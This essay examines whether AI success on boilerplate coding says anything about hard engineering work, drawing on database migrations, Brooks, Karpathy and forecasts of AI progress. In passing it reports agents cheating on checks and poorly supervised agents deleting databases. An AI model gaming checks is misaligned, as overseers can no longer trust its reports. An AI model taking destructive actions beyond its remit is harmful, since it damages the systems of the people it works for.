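# Does AI success on routine programming say anything about hard engineering work?

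## What counts as routine and what counts as hard in engineering

Language models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text. Engineers first found them useful for writing boilerplate, which is code that follows a well-known pattern and requires few decisions. From that experience, many people conclude that models will take over the routine part of engineering while experts remain necessary for the hard part. We can call this the residue view. The opposing underestimation view holds that people keep setting the limits of these systems too low and that newer models soon pass them. Some of the disagreement arises because "hard" can mean several different things.

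Much of the evidence in the dispute comes from tests of agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so that they can act, see the result and continue. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems. The success rate is the share of attempts that a system completes correctly. We can infer little about an engineer's job from a 90% success rate without knowing what the tasks were and what made them difficult.

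### One job, six tasks

Many large companies eventually have to move a payments database to a new system while customers keep paying. Uber did this with its payment ledger, which holds the financial records of the whole business since 2017. The move took two years, covered more than a trillion entries and caused no downtime. A job like this involves at least six different tasks.

Data-access code is a clear example of boilerplate. An application needs classes to read and write each database table, and Microsoft's *Scaffolding (Reverse Engineering)* documents a tool that generates them without a language model. The tool reads the schema, which is the database's description of its tables, columns and links, and turns each table into a class, each column into a property and each link into a relationship in the code. It can't generate anything the schema doesn't describe. For example, the schema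 doesn't record whether one class should inherit from another, so programmers have to add inheritance themselves.

Part of writing tests is also routine. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists routine test generation, scaffolding and straightforward bug fixing among the tasks that now look more exposed to AI. In Uber's payment system, for example, the entries in any money order must sum to zero, since no money may appear or vanish. Once somebody has stated that rule, the test for it takes a few lines. Deciding which conditions the tests have to cover is harder.

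Converting the schema means rewriting the old database's structure for the new one, and some parts are much easier to convert than others. *Converting database schemas using DMS Schema Conversion*, a manual from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a service in which a rules-based engine does the first pass, generative AI can convert more of what remains, and people finish the rest. Tables and indexes convert readily. Stored procedures, which are programs that live inside the database, are harder. AWS says that in moves from Oracle to PostgreSQL, senior database architects can take days or weeks to rewrite them by hand. AWS (2026) has since opened the service to agents, which can run a conversion project through to export, and gives them predefined procedures so they don't have to improvise.

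Somebody also has to design a switch-over that customers do not notice. Stripe, which processed $1 trillion in payments in 2023, built a platform for moving data between its database servers. The platform copies a snapshot of the data, replays every later write onto the copy, and compares the copy with the original. To switch, it raises a version number on the old server, which then rejects all reads and writes for that data. It waits for the last outstanding writes to reach the new server and then publishes the new route. This takes less than two seconds, and requests that fail in the gap succeed on a retry. Writes also flow back from the new server to the old one, so engineers can reverse the switch if something goes wrong. By late 2025 the interruption typically lasted only milliseconds, according to InfoQ's *Stripe's Zero-Downtime Data Movement Platform Migrates Petabytes with Millisecond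 Traffic Switches* (2025).

Some corruption appears only under load. Uber's engineers sent copies of live requests to the new store and compared its answers with the old ones, which they call shadow validation. A mismatch could mean a bug in the new code, a record that went wrong years earlier, or an index that was running a few seconds behind. Live traffic mostly touches recent records, so the engineers needed a second, offline comparison to find faults in the rest. Its largest single job covered 760 billion records. Uber also estimates that loading three years of data in three months puts about ten times the normal traffic on the system.

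Someone must first decide whether to migrate at all. TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, ran on the systems of its former parent, Lloyds. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB could stay on the Lloyds platform until 2024, have a new operator run a copy of it, or move to a different platform, which it did in April 2018. No test suite can check whether such a decision is right. Uber made another such decision in 2016, when its engineers found no perfect way to keep ledger balances consistent and settled on DynamoDB, an Amazon database that later became expensive at Uber's scale.

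### Four sources of hardness

Engineering work can be hard because it is long, because it is novel, because nobody has specified what the result should be, or because it is difficult to check. Length has an obvious measure in human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes. The other three have no such ready unit. For a large payments database, rough ratings of the six tasks might look like this:

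| Task | Length | Novelty | Missing specification | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating data-access code | Minutes with a tool | None | Little | Low |
| Writing tests | Days to weeks | Low | Some: which conditions matter | Low for each test, high for the whole set |
| Converting the schema | Days to months | Low | Little: the old system sets the standard | Low for tables, higher for procedures |
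| Designing the switch-over | Months | Moderate | Little: lose nothing, stay online | High |
| Diagnosing corruption under load | Unpredictable | Often high | Little: the records must match | High |
| Deciding whether to migrate | Weeks | Low | High | Very high: the answer may take years |

A task can rank high in one column and low in another. Stripe's engineers could not load data onto a server fast enough, and neither batching the writes nor adjusting the database's settings helped much. Then they sorted the data to match the database's storage structure, and the speed rose tenfold. Finding that solution took some insight, but a simple speed measurement confirmed that it worked. Such a task is checkable, meaning that a program can verify success quickly. The decision to migrate is a judgement task, because it takes a competent person to assess it or later events to show whether it was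 right.

Uber had the opposite problem. Its standard for a correct copy was clear, since the new answer had to equal the old one, but checking was slow. The engineers estimated they needed about 100 million comparisons to confirm 99.9999% agreement, which would take a little over a day at 1,000 a second. Confirming 99.99999% would have taken 12 days per check and, in their view, slowed the project to a halt. They therefore made 99.9999% their upper bound. Although the check looked purely technical, this was partly a business judgement: they accepted that about a million records in a trillion might be corrupt because the savings from the move outweighed the possible cost.

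TSB's migration failed even though the long part of the job went well. When regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, the Bank of England reported that the data had moved successfully but the new platform broke down immediately. TSB did not return to normal business until December 2018. The direct causes were largely ordinary-sounding faults of configuration, capacity and coding. The BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* suggests why nobody caught them in time. The IT supplier had reportedly tested only one of two new data centres. More tests of the same kind would not have helped much, but TSB accepted that testing both centres might have revealed the problems.

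### Two older distinctions

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as code. How easy a person finds the task does not matter. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque both counted as non-routine in 2003, though most adults do them without much thought.

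Some boilerplate is routine in this sense, such as the data-access classes that Microsoft's tool generates from fixed rules. Other boilerplate probably is not. A programmer recognises the usual shape of a settings page or a test file without being able to state every rule behind it, and a language model can learn that shape from examples. In schema conversion, whatever the rules-based engine cannot convert is non-routine, at least for that engine, and generative AI now converts part of it. So "routine" in the economists' sense and "easy for a language model" are different properties, and an argument cannot assume that one implies the other. Autor and colleagues tied their boundary to the technology of the time, writing that non-routine cognitive tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computerization and mentioning neural networks in a footnote as a technology under development.

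Unlike the economists, who classified tasks, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks classified difficulties. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, calls a difficulty essential if it comes from the nature of software, meaning the interlocking concepts that stay the same however a programmer expresses them. Accidental difficulties, such as awkward languages or slow machines, come from the way software is produced at a given time. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it completely multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*), so a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would keep the gain below twofold.

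Boilerplate is accidental complexity. Brooks writes of syntactic material that adds "no new information content", and the software engineer who blogs as fffej explicitly calls boilerplate accidental in *Software Engineering is dead (again)*. Accidental work can still be hard. Converting a stored procedure changes only how its concepts are expressed, so it is accidental almost by definition, yet it can occupy a senior architect for weeks. Stripe's sorting trick depended on how one particular database stores its data, which is also accidental in Brooks's sense. Some essential decisions are trivial, such as whether a refund may exceed the original payment.

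Brooks says the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build, which corresponds most closely to missing specification. He adds that even perfect verification can only establish that a program meets its specification, so a verified program may still not be one that anybody wanted. His argument is strongest against tools that only make designs easier to express. His distinction between essence and accident does not settle whether a model can do some of the designing.

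### Three claims that people run together

People who say that AI is "only good at boilerplate" may be making any of three claims. The weak claim is that success on easy tasks does not show that a model can do hard ones. The strong claim is that models can do only easy tasks. The labour claim is that experts will still be needed.

The weak claim is almost undeniable, as a little probability shows. Let *H* stand for "this model can design a safe switch-over" and *E* for "this model writes correct data-access code". After seeing *E*, a reasonable observer multiplies the prior odds of *H* by P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*). If nearly every current model writes the code correctly, whether or not it could design the switch-over, that ratio is close to one and the odds hardly change.

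The weak claim, that success on routine programming is little evidence either way about hard engineering work, does not entail the strong claim that AI cannot do hard engineering work. An employer who has only watched a candidate write boilerplate does not know whether she can design a payments migration. Supporting the strong claim requires giving models hard tasks under fair conditions and recording failures. A single clear success on a hard task would refute the general claim, though a narrower version, such as one about judgement tasks, could survive.

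The labour claim follows fairly naturally if the strong claim is true and the hard work still needs doing. Autor and colleagues reason that routine and non-routine tasks are imperfect substitutes, so a fall in the price of routine work does not eliminate demand for non-routine work. That reasoning depends on people still doing the non-routine work. If models can do hard tasks too, the labour claim needs other support.

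Brooks thought it impossible for clients to specify a modern software product completely before trying some versions of it, and fffej argues from the same difficulty that somebody will always have to ask the awkward questions. It is less obvious that this person must be an engineer. Feldt and colleagues separate claims about capability from claims about adoption and organisational change, because trust, compliance and procurement can delay a change that is already technically possible. Those delays alone could keep experts necessary for years.

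The law can also require a human in a role. Since 2016, British rules have made banks assign specified responsibilities to individual senior managers. After the TSB failure, the Bank of England fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, who had assured the board that the supplier was ready without first getting enough evidence. The fine was £81,620. Even if a model could have run the entire migration, TSB would still have needed a person in that post. The rules do not set the number of engineers who should work under that person.

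## The case that skilled engineers keep the hard part

People who think skilled engineers will keep the hard part have two different reasons. Some think models lack an ability that hard engineering requires. Others think the models' abilities hardly matter, because companies need people to choose what to build and to take responsibility for the result. The first reason could turn out to be wrong as soon as the next model is released, but the second could still hold even if a model wrote perfect code.

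The capability version of the argument is that models do well where their training contains plenty of examples and the goal is clear, and that hard engineering work offers neither. If so, success on routine work does not carry over to hard work.

### Karpathy and nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, gave a detailed account of this kind from his own work. In October 2025 he released nanochat, which covers every step of building a small ChatGPT clone in about 8,000 lines of code. It had taken him a little over a month. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on the project, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why.

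Karpathy answered that agents are very good at boilerplate and at anything that appears often on the internet, because their training data is full of it. He had built nanochat in his own way, and everything in it had to fit together precisely. His main example involved eight processors training one model together. Each processor calculates gradients, the adjustments that would reduce the model's errors, from different data. The processors then combine their gradients so that their copies of the model stay identical. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine and put it in a different part of the program. The agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added error handling he did not want and called outdated library functions. Once he cleaned up after them, they saved him no effort.

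Agents did help Karpathy with two parts of nanochat. One was a report generator, which he described as closer to boilerplate. The other was the tokenizer, which cuts text into units for the model. He wanted a faster version in Rust, a language he was fairly new to, and he already had a Python version he fully understood and tests to check the new one. Elsewhere he relied on autocomplete, typing the first few letters in the right place and letting a model finish the line. He told Patel that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". AI research consists largely of such code, so he expected progress to be slower than many of his colleagues did.

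In November, Andrej Karpathy still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents wrote about 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. His example was a video dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* that by March he had not written a line of code in months.

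Karpathy did not conclude that engineers had become unnecessary. In January he complained that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, seldom asked for clarification, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In February he thought deep expertise might be "even more of a multiplier than before" at the top of the profession, according to Briefly's *The guy who coined vibe coding says AI is making programming 'unrecognizable'*. In a later talk, summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said that people cannot outsource their understanding and that he was becoming the bottleneck, the step that limits total output however fast the others become. He had moved a good way from the capability version of the residue view towards the organisational one.

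All of this is one expert's report about his own work, and his projects may have changed along with the models. He made the statements from January to March, while working independently. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) dates his move to Anthropic, which sells coding agents, to May, so his later remarks come from a vendor's employee. Even so, if agents did become useful to him in December, the shortage of examples he blamed in October was not the whole obstacle, because the amount of unusual code on the internet can hardly have grown much in two months.

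### How well the three steps hold

The first step was more plausible when models learned almost entirely by imitating text. Developers now also train them by trial and error, called reinforcement learning. As Karpathy explained to Patel, a model attempts a maths problem hundreds of times, its answers are checked, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, but at least one attempt must succeed for training to have anything to reinforce. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

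Plentiful examples are therefore helpful but not essential, at least for checkable tasks. A clear goal is harder to do without, because training needs some way to tell success from failure. Chris Paxton, who writes about robotics, says in *What Remains of Software Engineering* (November 2026) that reinforcement learning relies on well-posed problems with clear objectives, and that these are a minority of the problems people need to solve. The first step of the argument still holds if it relies mainly on the need for a clear goal and much less on the need for examples.

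Karpathy's own experiments count somewhat against the second step, that hard work lacks both. In March 2026, using a system he called autoresearch, he gave an agent a small model's training code, a single number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which also made a larger model train 11% faster. The agent was working on the nanochat project, and according to the newsletter Latent Space, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Five months earlier, agents had been no net help to Karpathy on the same project.

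The two tasks were different, though. In October Karpathy wanted code that fitted a design he had largely in his head, whereas in March he wanted to lower a number, and the agent had only 630 lines to deal with. Critics said he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically adjust a model's design and settings. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker, since his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and search the internet. Latent Space conceded in its summary that the improvements did not amount to novel research. But the result shows that a project can be unusual as a whole and still contain valuable work with a clear goal.

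Novel work also tends to consist of familiar parts. In October, Patel asked Karpathy why the models couldn't add the techniques in nanochat, since they were already in published papers. Karpathy said that the models had some knowledge of the techniques but could not fit them into his code and its assumptions. Combining gradients across processors is not new, but he did it in an unusual place and for unusual reasons. The agents seem to have failed at least as much because this wasn't specified as because it was novel, although they kept returning to the standard component, which suggests that telling them once was not enough.

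The last step, that success on routine work does not carry over to hard work, is sound, but it is only the weak claim. To reach the strong claim, that models cannot do hard work, a defender of the residue view must also assume that models succeed *only* where they have examples and a clear goal. Reinforcement learning has already weakened that assumption for work that is novel but checkable. Karpathy now says that a swarm of agents can improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. The strong claim is easier to defend for work that is poorly specified or hard to check.

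The hard part may not stay with skilled engineers. MindStudio, an AI vendor, reports on its blog that Karpathy expects almost everything to become verifiable eventually, though some things will take much more effort than others. Uber's engineers did something like this by hand when they turned a vague worry about errors in a copied ledger into a count of mismatched records. It is harder to see how to do the same for a decision such as whether to migrate at all.

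### Deciding, executing and delivering

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) divide software development into three layers in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Deciding covers framing the problem, specifying the product and planning. Executing covers design and implementation. Delivering covers testing, verification, integration and maintenance. Engineers move back and forth between these layers throughout a project. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has greatly compressed the middle layer and left the outer two largely unchanged. Their case doesn't rest on what models can't do, because they think making execution instant and perfect would now be only a small further change.

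Narayanan and Kapoor's middle layer covers a lot of work. In a payments migration, it would include the data-access code, the design of the switch-over, and nearly everything that Karpathy found too "intellectually intense" for agents in October 2025. Someone who holds the capability version would want to reserve much of that work for skilled engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor can concede it to AI and still expect companies to need skilled engineers.

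They say that writing code was never the bottleneck, and they cite a 2019 paper that reports studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. By Brooks's arithmetic, if everything else took as long as before, removing all the coding would raise output by about 10% at the low end and multiply it by about 2.6 at the high end. The low figure fits their claim, but the high one is hard to reconcile with it because coding took up most of the working day. Their more direct evidence is a study in which agents increased the amount of code far more than the number of software releases.

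They name three bottlenecks: deciding what to build, verifying and taking responsibility for what the team delivers, and the deep understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings that both require. They argue that deciding what to build is hard to automate because it involves users' needs, market signals, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Junior engineers learn that specifying what to build takes surprisingly long and that skimping on it causes more trouble later.

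There are two arguments that skilled engineers will remain responsible for delivering software. The first is that today's AI is so unreliable that a team shipping critical code without fully testing and understanding it would endanger itself and its customers. The second is that even if AI becomes reliable, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. On this view, the future engineer would be like a crane operator, who supervises and controls the machine that does the heavy lifting.

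Narayanan and Kapoor write that capability limits are not why the outer layers have resisted AI, but unreliability is a capability limit, and better models could remove it. The argument from accountability does not have this weakness, but it depends on society choosing to keep people in control, which it may not do. Some critics expect companies to find the supervision too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that cases of badly supervised agents deleting databases make the news because they are unusual. They also admit that nobody has good data on whether poorly supervised use is becoming more common in high-stakes work, and call this one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

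Other engineers agree that writing code is no longer the main difficulty, but they disagree about what is. *The Future of Software Engineering* (Thoughtworks, 2026) reports that verification came up as the bottleneck in session after session at a June 2026 retreat of senior technologists. Participants repeatedly called for clear accountability but reached no consensus on who should bear it. Adam Wolff works on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and his team uses such agents to produce 90% of its production code. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, he says the new bottleneck is making decisions about architecture. Those decisions are arguably part of design, which Narayanan and Kapoor place in the layer that AI has already compressed.

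Paxton shares their view that people will keep making the decisions, but he would hand much of the checking to agents. He thinks it is increasingly a waste of time for a person to review every line of code. He would have agents review the code and a colleague read their report, mainly to confirm that the change was worth making. If teams can work that way without more failures, the delivery layer will need less human work too, and machines may end up doing most of the verification even if it is the bottleneck today.

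### Decisions that move upward

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will take over more and more decisions, but they deny that this will leave people with less to decide. They argue that once every company can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any company an advantage, so people turn to higher-level decisions that still can. They see "no ceiling" to this process because software keeps growing more complex.

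Stated like this, the claim is hard to test because it fits either outcome. Supporters can say that the deciding layer has resisted automation if AI cannot make a decision, and that the valuable decisions have moved to a higher level if it can.

The argument also has a gap. If every bank can have an AI plan its database migration equally well, planning migrations gives no bank an edge, and the edge must come from somewhere else. That could be better human decisions, but it could equally be cheaper computing power, exclusive data or a trusted name. To conclude that the advantage moves to people, Narayanan and Kapoor must also assume that, at some higher level, a person working with AI still decides better than AI alone. That is a claim about capability, so on this point their version of the residue view depends on what models can do after all.

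The premise that people keep adding value by moving to higher-level decisions is testable, at least in principle. A company with many similar products could let AI alone make a certain class of decisions for a random half of them, and have people and AI decide together for the rest. It would then compare revenue, customer losses and serious failures a year or two later. The premise would be wrong if the products run by AI alone did as well, and continued to do so when the company repeated the trial with higher-level decisions, up to which products to build. A poor result for people at one level would not be enough to refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor already expect AI to take over the lower levels. To make the claim refutable in practice, they would have to name in advance a level at which they expect people to keep adding value, and a date.

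Even if engineers' decisions do move to a higher level, it is unclear how many people those decisions would occupy. TSB's choice of a new platform mattered more than any line of code in the migration, but a small group at a bank makes such a choice perhaps once a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect growing demand for software to keep engineers busy. That is a separate argument about the market, and it does not follow from decisions moving to a higher level.

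### Engineers who say that coding is not solved

By the summer of 2026, some people in the industry were saying that coding was "solved". Two engineers who wrote against this slogan disagree about how much of it is true.

Waldek Mastykarz, a developer advocate at Microsoft, grants in *"Coding is solved" misses the point* (2026) that models are getting close to solving the problem of turning a clear specification into working software. He says engineers still need knowledge of the organisation. In an established company, the request might be just to add a button, but the engineer has to find out which service should own the new function, whether a suitable interface already exists, what security rules apply and why nobody added the button before. A weekend project raises none of these questions, which is why he thinks the same model can seem magical on the weekend project and merely helpful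 at work.

Some of those questions have written answers. An agent with access to the code and the company's documents can look for an existing interface much as a new employee would. But the reason nobody added the button may exist only in the memory of someone who was in a meeting years ago. Mastykarz's argument is strongest for such unwritten knowledge, and a company could reduce how much of it there is by writing more down. He also describes AI as moving up from implementation towards solution design, product design and business objectives, and gives no reason why it should stop at any particular level.

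Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer who writes about reliability, argues in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) that software has become much cheaper to create, but that most of its cost lies in maintenance, reliability, security and scaling. He lists four kinds of software whose code nobody strictly needs to read: personal tools, proofs of concept, throwaway automation and deliberate cyberattacks. The first three can tolerate errors, and the fourth puts somebody else at risk. Most software that companies pay engineers to write is different, he says, because mistakes in finance, healthcare or aviation can lose money or kill people. How closely engineers need to understand the code depends on how much risk the business can bear, how many people use the system, how well its design contains a failure and how quickly somebody would notice one.

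Ewerlöf argues that ownership stays with engineers. Nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so a person has to be accountable, and in his view people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. Addy Osmani, in a conference talk from July 2026, likewise wants someone to be able to explain what an agent changed, why it was safe and what happens if that judgement is wrong. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) adds that this need grows as models get more powerful.

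Accountability depends less on understanding than Ewerlöf suggests. When the Bank of England fined TSB's former chief information officer, it cited missing evidence, not a failure to read the code. Senior people routinely rely on tests, audits and the word of specialists to answer for systems they could not rebuild. If agents can supply evidence of that quality, a person will still have to be accountable, but may not need to know the code. Ewerlöf could fairly reply that somebody has to judge the evidence, and that models sometimes cheat on checks.

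His claim about capability is weaker. He calls coding one of the last areas that current language models will take over, because computers do not tolerate logical mistakes, and he attributes the models' success so far to feeding error messages back to them until the errors disappear. But that strict feedback makes it possible to train models by trial and error. Mastykarz and Paxton both think that people keep an important role, but they regard implementation as the part that models do best.

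### What each version rules out

The original capability version of the argument, based on a shortage of examples, predicts that agents will do much worse on unusual code than on ordinary code, even when the goal is equally clear. Researchers could test this by asking agents to make the same changes in pairs of projects that do the same job, one built in the standard way and the other built with its own documented conventions, as nanochat was. If the agents did equally well on both, a shortage of examples would no longer be a good reason to expect failure.

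The narrower version, which relies on clear goals and easy checks, allows for that result. It rules out reliable success on work that has neither, such as turning a client's vague complaint into a system the client still wants to use two years later. Testing AI on such work is slow and expensive, and it requires human judges. Quick automatic tests can't settle the question, because any task they can score is by definition easy to check.

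Narayanan and Kapoor's organisational version already allows for perfect execution, so no score on a coding test counts against it. It would be wrong if ordinary firms, under ordinary laws, shipped critical software that no engineer had specified or understood, and had no more failures and lost no more customers than their competitors. Ewerlöf's position would be wrong if this happened at banks, hospitals and airlines. Mastykarz's would be weakened if an agent with a new employee's access to a ten-year-old system could settle the questions about the button as well as an engineer who had worked there for years.

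## The case that models are repeatedly underestimated

People who hold the underestimation view think Karpathy's quick change of mind about coding agents is typical. They claim that people who say AI can't do something, or who predict when it will, are too pessimistic more often than ordinary forecasting error would explain, and that these forecasters tend to find out they were wrong sooner than they expected.

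A median forecast is one that the forecaster thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, so an unbiased forecaster should miss about equally often in each direction. If the questions were independent, ten forecasts in a row would all be too low by luck about once in a thousand times (1/2¹⁰). But questions about AI mostly aren't independent. One improvement in training can raise scores in maths, coding and security at once, so ten low forecasts may reflect only one or two surprises.

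### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress and works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In mid-January 2026 the longest time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 14 January, Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

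Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Growth had looked faster recently, so Cotra raised her forecast a little. Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative", and her new guess for December was over 100 hours.

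She did not take the 12 hours literally. METR had few long tasks, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On Planned Obsolescence, she explained that she put more weight on the 19 tasks that would take a person over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the models had already reached the top of Cotra's January range but were still well short of her March guess. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities are getting harder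 to measure. Even so, Cotra's January forecast was clearly too low, although she may have overcorrected in March.

In January Cotra had also named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Models had clearly managed two of the likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably managed a third, writing a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, they had arguably managed only one, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal. They were still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

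Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete about one of the five harder tasks by December, and it had completed about one by August, so her predictions were modestly biased at most. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

### Who guessed low, and by how much

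In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

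Todd's forecasts were mostly higher than other people's but still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems whose answers a program can check. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models scored 53% at the end of 2025.

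The largest forecasting error Todd reports is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Expectations had risen somewhat by the time of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

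Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but forecasters also underestimated AI in a tournament that fixed its questions in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. They were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and it cost $7.50.

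People who already expected fast progress did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on cybersecurity (62% against an actual 82%) and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems (88% against 80.9%). Cotra, who came third in that contest, overestimated nearly every benchmark.

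Some forecasters expected even more progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by two of the scenario's writers, found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. The evidence of underestimation is therefore strongest for the public and for forecasters without a special interest in AI, weaker for AI experts, and very weak for the people most excited about AI.

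### Why people guess low

The simplest reason people underestimate models is that their information is out of date. In late 2024, when the best FrontierMath score was 2%, a group of forecasters predicted the best score for the end of 2025. Within weeks, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this was already above the median of the forecasts made before the announcement. Anyone who judges today's models by a free or cheap one they tried last year makes the same mistake.

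Outdated figures also affected forecasts of AI companies' revenue. The survey that Epoch AI analysed gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year for three leading companies, when the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and the other factor of 1.4 came from growth that no data available at the time would have shown.

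People also underestimate models because of poor elicitation, which means they don't use the prompts, tools, budget and set-up that would get a model's best performance. In forecasting, for example, start-ups build a harness around a model, which is software that gives it tools and a procedure to follow. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Somebody who only asks a chatbot for a forecast may conclude that AI can't do what a specialised system did months ago.

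It can also be unclear whether a model could do a task if nobody has tried hard to get it to. One of the tasks Cotra thought agents were more likely to manage was organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. By August she had found no documented case, but she suspected that agents might manage it if somebody spent more effort and money than the task would justify. A failure is stronger evidence that agents can't do a task when somebody has made that effort. One project built a harness specially for the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, and its agents won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 games two levels higher. Cotra thought more practice would probably have helped them, but not enough to match top players.

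A third cause is that people tend to expect linear growth when growth is exponential. Todd admits making this mistake with benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Extending the trend in a straight line would have underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later. Scores between 0% and 100% often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor each year. The odds had grown about 33-fold in a year, and nine more months at that rate would give 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Adding 38 points a year would give about 69%.

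The curve explains only part of the underestimation, however. If the calculation starts from o3's 24% in December 2024, the odds only about doubled in 2025, and the same method predicts just 54% for September 2026. On that reading, progress really did speed up, and even a forecaster who understood the curve would have guessed too low.

Cotra extrapolated an exponential trend, so linear thinking can't have misled her. She and Todd both had to choose between a slow trend with years of data and a faster one that had only recently appeared. Todd says his forecasts often landed halfway between the two. That was a sensible hedge at the time, but the forecasts were too low because the faster trend continued.

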